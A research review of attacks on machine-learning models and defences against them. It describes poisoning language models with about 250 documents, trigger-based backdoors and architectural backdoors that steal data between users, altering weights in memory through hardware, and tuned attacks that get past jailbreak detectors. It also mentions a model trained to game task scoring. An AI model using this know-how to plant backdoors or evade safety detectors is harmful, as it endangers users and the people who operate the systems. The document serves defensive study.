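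However, attackers do not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues used them against only one of the 12 defences they tested, and the contestants typed their attacks by hand. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the most successful one. It would also be hard to know if a criminal had used gradients, because the victim sees only the altered input.

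Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computation it took to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day is not secure in the way that good encryption is. Athalye and colleagues likewise say that a model is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. However, when the search attack succeeded against the defences on Gemini, it typically needed only 14 to 46 queries.

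The attackers had feedback that real attackers may lack. The search received each filter's confidence score, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually sees neither. They may be able to practise on their own account if the agent is sold publicly, but not if a company built it for internal use. The success rates that Nasr and colleagues report are probably higher than real attackers would achieve against an internal agent.

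A defence that only makes attacks take more effort can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard also raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 46, which could matter to a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, though hardly to one that allows unlimited attempts. Developers who justify a defence this way need to measure how much effort it takes to break, as FAR.AI does for jailbreaks. A low success rate on a static test set does not measure that effort, because the attacks in the set are not designed to get around the defence.

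## What happens when the attack comes through training data, model files or hardware?

Input filters and adversarial training are designed to protect an intact model from bad inputs. An attacker who can change the training data, the model file or the memory of the machine running the model doesn't need a suspicious input. An ordinary name can trigger a backdoor, and a model with altered weights may give bad answers to every user.

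### Poisoned documents

Language model developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would need more documents.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text,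 which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Including repeats, they trained 72 models.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 200; an increase of 50 already means noticeably worse text. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor worked about equally well.

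The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to control 0.1% of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This undermines any defence that relies on the poison being a noticeable share of the data. Adding clean text does not dilute the attack, and spot checks will hardly ever find it. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 random documents from the largest model's training set would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250. A filter that removed 90% of the poison would help more, but the attacker could respond by planting 2,500 documents, still far fewer than 155,000.

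The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase, so ordinary safety tests would probably have missed the backdoor.

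These experiments did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic later safety training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

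Souly and colleagues suggest defending against poisoning by filtering the data, continuing to train on clean text, and searching the finished model for backdoors. They point out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. With jailbreaks, the attacker can usually study the defence before choosing an attack.

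### Clean data that strengthens a poison

A developer might also test a suspect dataset by training a small trial model on it and looking for bad behaviour. This test can miss data that is harmful only when mixed with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*.

In their main experiment, they told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all plain lists with no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

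Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German.

The effect also appeared where the poison was easier to see. In one experiment, the poisoned examples gave obsolete names for birds, and the model began to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. In another, the examples showed a model gaming the scoring of its tasks when instructed to, and the researchers then asked unrelated questions with the same instruction and counted the misaligned answers. In a third, which used a small image classifier, the examples were handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner, wrongly labelled as 7.

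| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifier reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In a simplified form, suppose the model predicts how strongly to show a trait, such as speaking German, from two features:

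trait = a · task + b · trigger.

Every poisoned example contains both the task (number lists) and the trigger (Michael), so the data determine only the sum a + b. Training tends to tie the trait to the task, which makes a large and b small. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait hardly shows. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they push a towards zero, and b has to grow to fit the poisoned examples.

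Consistent with this explanation, removing the name Michael from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect, and adding unrelated training data did not produce it. The clean data must resemble the poison, but a developer who buys a dataset for a task may well already have clean examples of that task.

The attack does not always need clean data. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Gemma answered in German 74% of the time. Still, the results are a good reason to run trials on the full training mixture instead of on each dataset separately. Even then, a trial would reveal a backdoor only if the testers happened to include the trigger.

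In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass screening for harmful content and still make a model misaligned.

### A model file that mixes up its users

Besides weights, a model file may list the operations that turn an input into an answer. An attacker who can edit this list can add an architectural backdoor without poisoning any data.

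*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) uses such a backdoor to attack batching, in which a service runs requests from several users through the model together. Services often do this to make full use of expensive chips. The operator assumes that each answer depends only on that user's request. In the altered model, a few extra operations check whether any request contains the attacker's trigger and, if one does, move data between users in the same batch. The victim's request is harmless, so a filter that examines it will find nothing wrong.

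The researchers built three versions:

- "Set" sends the attacker's answer to the victim.
- "Get" sends the victim's answer to the attacker.
- "Steer" changes the model's internal values so that it tends to respond to the victim in a chosen way.

The first two copy memory, so they work whenever the trigger activates them. Steering is less certain to work, and the researchers tested it on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they tried to make the model repeat the victim's question, which could expose private text. With the change in the best place for each model, this worked for 88%, 100% and 99% of samples, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. One model's results ranged from 7% to 88% depending on the place, but an attacker can try every place beforehand.

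Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a model file before anyone uses it. It traces which users' requests could influence each value in the calculation:

1. Give each user in the batch a number, and label that user's input with it.
2. Follow the model's operations in order. For each value, record the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it.
3. When an operation combines two values labelled (a, b) and (c, d), label the result (min(a, c), max(b, d)).
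4. At the end, check that each user's answer carries only that user's number.

For example, a value from user 2 has the label (2, 2) and one from user 5 has (5, 5). Adding the values gives a result labeled (2, 5), and the unequal numbers show that the users' data has mixed. Further combinations can only widen the range, so an attacker cannot hide the mixing with more arithmetic. Recording two numbers instead of a full list of users keeps the check fast, and checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes.

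The check can be run without knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal, so it can catch an unforeseen backdoor as long as the backdoor works by passing information between users through the listed operations.

The researchers ran the program on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. It proved 361 safe, found leaks between users in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The program requires data of fixed size and a rule for every operation in the file, and some models don't meet these conditions.

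None of the 269 leaks appears to be deliberate. They came from a common method of compressing numbers, which finds the smallest and largest values in the whole batch and rounds every value to a scale between them. One user's unusually large value can therefore slightly change the rounding for everyone else in the batch. This would probably be hard to exploit, but it means many published models lack the separation between users that operators assume.

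A proof of safety applies only to the input size tested, so an operator has to check every version in use. It also assumes that the compiler, the software that prepares the model file for a particular chip, has not been tampered with. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a corrupted compiler added a backdoor to a clean model after this check would have passed it.

### Changing a model while it runs

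An operator can compare a model file with the developer's original before loading it, but this assumes that the model stays the same in memory afterwards. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research challenging this assumption. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia was a partner in the demonstration.

The attack deliberately rewrites the model's weights in memory after the operator has verified them, rather than exploiting random hardware faults. The result is "an integrity gap" between the file the operator trusted and the model that produces the answers, according to research quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

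Servers contain several smaller computers that can reach the main memory, including the data processing unit, which handles network traffic, and the management controller, which lets staff operate the server remotely. Kalaycı (2026) states in the Turkish news report *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that an attacker must first gain access to one of these, and that certain protections must be switched off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change the server's memory. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes how to take over one of Nvidia's data processing units and attack the host server from it.

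In one demonstration, the researchers increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) adds that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. A prompt filter would not help, because both questions were ordinary. A filter on the model's answers might catch the medical advice, but a somewhat higher estimate of the risk of war looks like a normal answer.

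何 reports that Nvidia responded that strong memory protections block this route. According to Kalaycı, Eclypsium says such protections depend on how operators configure and use them. Both can be true, so the practical risk depends on how many operators have the protections switched on. Two outside hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN judged them credible. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells products that monitor this kind of hardware, but Nvidia took part in the work, so the basic mechanism is probably real.

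### Memory faults

Other attacks, such as Rowhammer, do use faults. The attacker's program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. It normally has to run on the same machine as the model, which is possible when customers share a cloud server. The attack breaks developers' assumption that memory keeps whatever a program stored there.

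*GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first such attack on Nvidia graphics processors with GDDR6, a common type of memory. Osborne reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) that changing a single bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can have this effect because it can make a weight far larger. In a widely used 16-bit format, changing the most significant bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, and a weight that large can drown out all the other values in the calculation.

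Such a collapse would be easy to notice, so a backdoor may be more useful to an attacker. Two earlier methods planted one in a small CIFAR-10 classifier by changing 84 and 12 bits, and a later method needed to change only one bit in a model. But *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that these methods did not account for all the bits that Rowhammer changes on a particular device. An attacker cannot freely choose which bits to flip, and unwanted changes nearby can outweigh the intended effect. *ROBBIN* designs the backdoor around the faults that the target's memory produces, which makes the attack more realistic but ties it to one device.

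Protecting the weights would not stop every attack of this kind. *JITterFlip* (2026) caused a single fault in the control code that the main processor uses to run a language model, without touching the graphics processor's memory. In one version of the attack, four models gave exactly the same answers as before but took 97 to 125 times as long. One request to Qwen3 went from 0.85 to 106 seconds. Checking the model's answers or weights would not reveal this energy-latency attack. Faults at other points in the code made the text worse.

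Memory faults can also give an attacker control of the whole host machine. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two independent teams that did this using faults in Nvidia graphics memory. The attack works only if IOMMU, which restricts the memory that a device can reach, is off. According to the post, it is off by default.

### What hardware defences cover

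Turning on the IOMMU is a simple first step. Operators can also use confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's administrators cannot normally read it. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's version should stop people with privileged access to the server, storage or network from seeing a model's weights. It does not cover physical attacks, information that leaks through signals such as timing, or a malicious software package from the model's own provider. It would therefore protect a model that contains a backdoor in the same way as one that does not.

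*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reports a physical attack on encrypted memory that replays old encrypted data to the processor. The attacker needs control of the server and has to fit a device to its memory, which rules out most outsiders but not a dishonest data centre operator.

Another approach is to keep checking the model after loading it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running cryptographic checks on the graphics processor, where they could keep up even with models larger than 100 gigabytes. Repeating the checks would limit how long an altered weight could go unnoticed. They would not help against *JITterFlip*, whose fault lies outside the weights, or against a backdoor already present when the developer recorded the reference values.

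### What has happened outside the laboratory

The poisoning, batching and hardware attacks described here were all experiments or demonstrations. Souly and colleagues state that they did not show a complete attack, since none of their backdoors had to survive realistic safety training. Attackers do seem to have an opportunity to poison pretraining data, however. The paper cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and poisoning 250 documents would be a much smaller task.

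Model files are the only route with evidence from systems in public use. The 269 leaking files were real models available for download, though no attacker had made them leak. Eclypsium's *securing supply chains for genai models and hardware* cites research that found malware in more than 100 models on Hugging Face. This shows that attackers already use shared models to reach their victims. It isn't evidence that anyone has used an architectural backdoor, because such malware usually targets the computer that loads the file, not the model's answers. Küchler and colleagues also see the main risk in third parties who convert or modify popular models and publish the results, rather than in rogue employees at the leading companies. An attacker who used their backdoor could not choose whose request shared a batch with the trigger, so the backdoor would suit indiscriminate theft or phishing better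 than an attack on a particular person.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for these routes than for jailbreaks, which leave a record in the conversation. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. If an attacker alters a model in memory, an investigator who later checks the model file will find it intact, and restarting the server erases the altered copy.

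## Can a model be made robust to attacks nobody has described?

A developer cannot train a model on an attack that nobody has described, but unknown attacks may share features with known ones. For example, they may look harmless to people or push a model's internal calculations in an unusual direction. Several defences rely on such shared features. Developers can also protect a model without recognising attacks, by proving that certain changes to its input cannot affect its output or by restricting what it can do after an attack succeeds.

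### Training on everything that looks similar

Nearly all the image attacks described so far have to leave the picture recognisable. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), uses this requirement to define the perturbation set. It replaces the Lp norm with LPIPS, the estimate of visual difference that also appears in MultiRobustBench. To compare two pictures, a program runs both through an image classifier and records the activations, the numbers that the classifier's layers compute on the way to an answer. If φ(x) is the list of these activations, suitably rescaled, the distance between the pictures is

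d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Shifting a picture by one pixel can change its pixel values a great deal, but a network's activations usually stay similar, so the distance between the activations is small. The perturbation set contains every picture within a distance ε of the original by this measure, and adversarial training then works as usual. The set can include noise, warps and recolouring, even though the developer never programs any of them.

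Dai and colleagues list the results for one such CIFAR-10 model. It was 71.6% accurate on unaltered pictures, 28.7% under L∞ noise, 33.3% under L2 noise, 64.5% under warps and 67.5% under recolouring. Its union accuracy over the four attacks was 27.8%. Dai and colleagues define an unforeseen attack by comparing perturbation sets, and they point out that the perceptual set contains a large part of these attacks, so by their definition the attacks were mostly foreseen.

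The set is so large that training cannot search it thoroughly. When an attacker used a stronger search with only half the distance allowed in training, the same model's accuracy fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing. Perceptual training therefore gives a model some protection against a wider range of attacks, but does not make it robust to everything that looks the same.

### Keeping a model's features steady

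Dai and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from attacks outside the training set. They describe a classifier as two functions, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns a picture into features and g turns the features into an answer. (In most of their experiments, h is the whole network and the features are its scores for each category.) The variation of h is the average, over pictures, of the largest difference in features that an attacker can produce:

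V(h, S) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

Suppose the developer trained against the set S, and the attacker has a larger set T that contains S. The extra harm has an upper limit, which follows in four steps:

1. For one picture x, let x_S be the most harmful picture in S(x) and x_T the most harmful one in T(x).
2. Assume that the loss changes by at most ρ times any change in g's output, and that this output changes by at most σ times any change in the features. Then the loss at x_T exceeds the loss at x_S by at most ρσ‖h(x_T) − h(x_S)‖₂.
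3. Because T(x) contains S(x), both pictures lie in T(x). Their features cannot differ by more than the largest difference within T(x).
4. Averaging over all pictures gives

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T).

The developer cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an "expansion function" s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h the developer might train. This function increases with its input and approaches zero as its input does. The limit then becomes ρσ · s(V(h, S)). The developer does not know s but can still lower the limit by reducing V(h, S), which depends only on the known attack.

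This assumption is easy to check when h is linear. If the attacker raises the noise limit from 8/255 to 12/255, the variation becomes exactly 1.5 times as large, so s(v) = 1.5v. Dai and colleagues prove that a similar function exists for linear features when the attacker adds another kind of Lp noise, as long as the features are not vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. But if the developer trains only on unaltered pictures, S(x) contains one picture, so every model has zero variation and in general no such function exists.

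For neural networks, the assumption has only experimental support. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of trained networks for each of two training attacks, and found that the variation under larger sets of L∞ and L2 noise always stayed below a modest multiple of the variation under the training attack. They did not measure warps or other kinds of change, and they acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

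Variation regularisation puts the idea into practice by adding a penalty to adversarial training:

minimise over f: E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ].

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Choosing it takes care because too strong a penalty can favor a useless model that has no variation because it gives every picture the same scores.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the union accuracy of an L∞-trained ResNet-18 against warps, recolouring and several kinds of noise from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.83% to 72.91%. With L2 training, accuracy against an attacker who could choose between the training noise and warps rose from 0.76% to 34.40%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only about three points. The method therefore helped against an attack for which the theory gives no guarantee,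 but most of these models still misclassified the large majority of pictures when the attacker could choose among all the attacks.

### Results on withheld image attacks

ImageNet-UA is a stricter test because the defender has no access to its eight attacks. The table gives results from Kaufmann and colleagues, where UA2 is the average accuracy under those attacks. The CIFAR-10 results come from a smaller version of the benchmark, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet results.

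| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 4/255 plus PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 8/255 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Meta Noise Generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 4/255, with 1,000 times as many pictures | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| 100 ImageNet categories | L∞ at 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
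| 100 ImageNet categories | L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| 100 ImageNet categories | Perceptual training | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| 100 ImageNet categories | Perceptual training plus variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PixMix blends training pictures with fractals and other intricate images. Used alone, it gave a UA2 of only 15.0%, though in a smaller network. Added to L∞ training, it raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, which few defences do. The Meta Noise Generator is a network that learns which noise to train a classifier on so that it resists several kinds of Lp noise at once. Kaufmann and colleagues compare its score of 51.1% with the 21.4% of an L2-trained model, but the L∞-trained model in the same table scored 39.8%, so a fairer estimate of its gain is about 11 points.

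Perceptual training also brought only a small gain, reaching 26.2% accuracy on attacked pictures against 25.0% for the best simple alternative, an L2-trained model. It was more accurate than that model on unaltered pictures too. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a larger rise, from 22.6% to 26.2%, but the L2-trained model appears in their full results. Adding variation regularisation raised accuracy on attacked pictures by a further 3.3 points, but the model still misclassified about seven in ten of them, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 5.6 points.

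### Gains nobody planned

Some of the largest improvements came from changes that had little or nothing to do with unforeseen attacks. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest UA2 in the table used ordinary L∞ training and a very large set of images made by a generative model. It matched the Meta Noise Generator and beat PixMix.

Pretraining on unlabeled pictures also helped. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 mainly in this pretraining and one new type of layer. Among models with about 198 million parameters, V2 reached a UA2 of 19.1%, compared with 10.6% for V1, and it scored about five points higher at two smaller sizes. Even CutMix, a common way to vary training data by pasting part of one picture into another, raised the UA2 of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 6.1%.

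Modern networks also benefit more from adversarial training. With L∞ training at 4/255 on the full ImageNet dataset, a ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 7.9%, while ConvNeXt-base reached 22.3% and ViT-base 25.8%. The two newer networks were also more than 12 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. A developer still using an old network may therefore gain more from replacing it than from any specialised defence.

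These gains are uneven, however. ConvNeXt-V2 failed under the JPEG attack, and DINOv2 failed under a stronger search. Because these networks were not designed to resist an attacker, nobody knows in advance which attacks they will resist. Kaufmann and colleagues also found diminishing returns from making models larger.

### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove whatever the attacker added. A diffusion model is a generative network that makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie and colleagues used one as a cleaner in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022):

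1. Add random noise to the incoming picture, enough to drown the attacker's changes but not the main content.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Neither network trains on attacked pictures, so the defence is not tied to one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues presented it as protection against unseen threats and reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 under L∞ noise of 8/255. The reasoning is strongest for faint noise. A slightly warped picture is still realistic, so the diffusion model is less likely to undo the warp.

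Diffusion-based purification is hard to test. An attacker needs a gradient that passes back through every cleaning step, which takes a lot of memory, and the added noise changes from one run to the next. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used a better approximation of the gradient, averaged over the random choices, and measured about 47% accuracy under attack instead of the 71% reported earlier. Adversarial training had achieved similar accuracy on the same dataset years before, so much of the reported advantage of purification came from testing it with a weak attack.

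Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in how earlier tests computed gradients, and in *DiffBreak* (2025) they also objected to cleaning each attacked picture only once. An attacker can often submit the same picture repeatedly until the random cleaning fails. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies helped somewhat, but another attack defeated that version too. Cleaning also slows every prediction, because the diffusion model has to run many times for each picture.

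### Perturbing a language model from the inside

With text, the developer faces the further problem that no simple distance measures how much a prompt has changed. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, avoid this by attacking the model's activations instead of its input. If f₁ stands for the model's early layers and f₂ for the rest, they solve

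minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f₂( f₁(x) + δ ), y ) ].

The inner search looks for the small change δ to the activations that most harms the model's behaviour, and training adjusts the later layers so that the model behaves well despite it. Activations vary continuously, so gradient search works much better on them than on words. The method may also protect against attacks that nobody has written, because many different prompts could push the model into a similar internal state, and a model that behaves well in that state should resist all of them.

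Casper and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from models without knowing the triggers, and to make models resist kinds of attack left out of training. They tested their method on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with standard adversarial training, it usually improved both robustness to new attacks and performance on ordinary inputs.

The developer still has to choose a perturbation set, now inside the model. A small limit ε may leave out states that a clever prompt can reach, while a large one may include states that no text can produce and so waste some of the model's capacity. The result also depends on which layer the developer perturbs. An attack that works through a very different internal mechanism could still succeed.

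### Jailbreaks left out of training

Researchers can hold out kinds of jailbreak for testing, as they do with image attacks. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a defence on some kinds and tested it on others. The defence adjusts attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. It leaves the original weights unchanged and multiplies the output of about a fifth of the heads by factors between 0.2 and 5 that depend on the prompt. Training chooses the heads and learns the factors together, so that the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones as before.

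In their strictest test, the training data consisted of 15 harmless prompts and 15 plainly harmful ones, with no jailbreaks. Five open-weight models then rejected an average of 96.4% of harmful prompts across nine kinds of test. The training had covered one of these kinds, plain harmful requests, and without it the average was still 96.1%.

The original models already rejected about 71%, so the defence accounts for only part of this figure. The improvement was largest for PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The original models rejected 49% of PAIR prompts and the defended ones 94%. Models trained on just one family of jailbreaks did at least as well, rejecting 98.3% after training on handwritten jailbreaks and 97.2% after training on machine-optimised ones.

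The defence also left the models useful. With AttentionSwitch, which was trained without jailbreaks, they answered 98.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 99.1% for the original models. They wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football, up from 8.6%. When Obidov and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole model on 30 examples that included jailbreaks, it rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but answered only 25% of ordinary ones.

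Other defences use a separate detector and leave the model's behaviour alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built a detector called MTK that needs no examples of jailbreaks. Its idea is that a jailbreak starts out looking like a harmful request and comes to look harmless as the model processes it:

1. Collect 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, and record the model's activations for each at every layer.
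2. For a new prompt, rank all 1,600 references at each layer by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
3. Note how high the nearest harmless references rank. An ordinary prompt has harmless neighbours throughout, while a jailbreak tends to have harmful ones at some layers.
4. Flag the prompt if its sequence of ranks is unusual compared with those of harmless prompts.

Across ten jailbreak attacks on Llama 2, MTK scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt 94% of the time on average. In a test with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The 2% figure is less surprising given that a quarter of MTK's harmless references were prompts of that sort.

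Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, aim at a narrower but still open-ended class of attacks. They assume that a prompt combines a goal with a framing, and that an attacker keeps the harmful goal while changing the framing until the model complies. In their simplified account, the model complies if

ω(F) · (r − b) > U,

where r and b are the rewards and penalties attached to the task, ω(F) is the weight that the framing F gives to each of them, and U is a threshold. A new framing can tip the decision without changing the task. To separate the two influences, they train a small network on pairs of prompts that share a goal but not a framing, and on pairs that share a framing but not a goal. Their detector, FrameShield, then looks for unusual framings. It does not need a list of known wordings, but it may not help when the attacker hides the goal itself, for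 example by encrypting it.

### When the attacker studies the detector

A defence can work on unfamiliar attacks and still fail against someone who studies it. JBShield is a detector that measures two signals in a language model's activations, one for harmful content and one for features typical of jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its designers reported that attacks tuned to it never succeeded against Llama 3.

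*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested JBShield again, using attacks designed with full knowledge of the model and detector. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded 1.0% of the time on JBShield's own test set, because the detector caught nearly every attempt. The search for a version tuned to the detector produced a candidate for 95 of 100 prompts, and 48.4% of those (about 46) succeeded. On another set of harmful requests, the tuned attack's success rate reached 53.4%. It kept the signal for harmful content low and left the other signal high, which avoided detection because JBShield flags a prompt only when both are high. Recalibrating the detector did not solve the problem.

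MTK's designers found the same weakness in four other detectors. They compared an ordinary automated attack with versions of it tuned to each detector. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught.

| Detector | Ordinary attack, Llama 2 | Tuned attack, Llama 2 | Tuned attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
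| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

MTK did much better than the others, though the tuned attack on Llama 2 still got past it about a quarter of the time. Part of its advantage may come from being hard to attack with gradients. A rank changes in sudden jumps, so Zhang and colleagues had to optimise a smooth substitute for it. Someone may find a better substitute, as happened with thermometer encoding.

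Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement for JBShield. Earlier research had found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Their detector takes 15 measurements of how closely the activations align with this direction, at several layers and positions in the prompt. If f is the list of measurements, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance for ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, the detector computes

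D = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ).

The new detector scores each prompt by how far its measurements are from the average, taking into account how much the measurements normally vary and how they vary together. The median score was 2.7 for ordinary prompts and 7.1 for the attacks that had beaten JBShield. Stopping the model from refusing tends to produce unusual measurements, which makes it harder for an attacker to do so without being detected. The best attack that Derya and Sunar designed against the detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing.

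These results are encouraging, but in both cases the people who built the detector also designed the attack on it. Thirteen image defences had likewise passed adaptive tests designed by their own builders before Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke them. Derya and Sunar also cite work that bypassed detectors that applied the same kind of distance to thousands of activations, so measuring more of the model does not make a detector safe.

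AttentionSwitch also lost some of its protection when the attack searched against the defended model. Trained without any jailbreaks, it rejected about 95% of two kinds of fixed attack. When the same two methods optimised their prompts against it, it rejected only 85%, so the share that got through nearly tripled. The original models rejected far fewer, 59%, under the same methods. This suggests that some of the protection is real, but that the test on held-out attacks overstated it.

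### Proofs about every change of one kind

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no attack of a specified kind can succeed, whoever designs it. For randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture, the size of change covered follows a simple formula. If the added noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the leading answer with probability p, greater than one half, no change with an L2 size below

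R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius R is about 0.64. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the picture harder to classify, which lowers p.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes with an L2 size below 0.5. Carlini and colleagues later raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classification. Diffusion models are therefore useful in certified defences, though their value for cleaning inputs without a certificate is doubtful.

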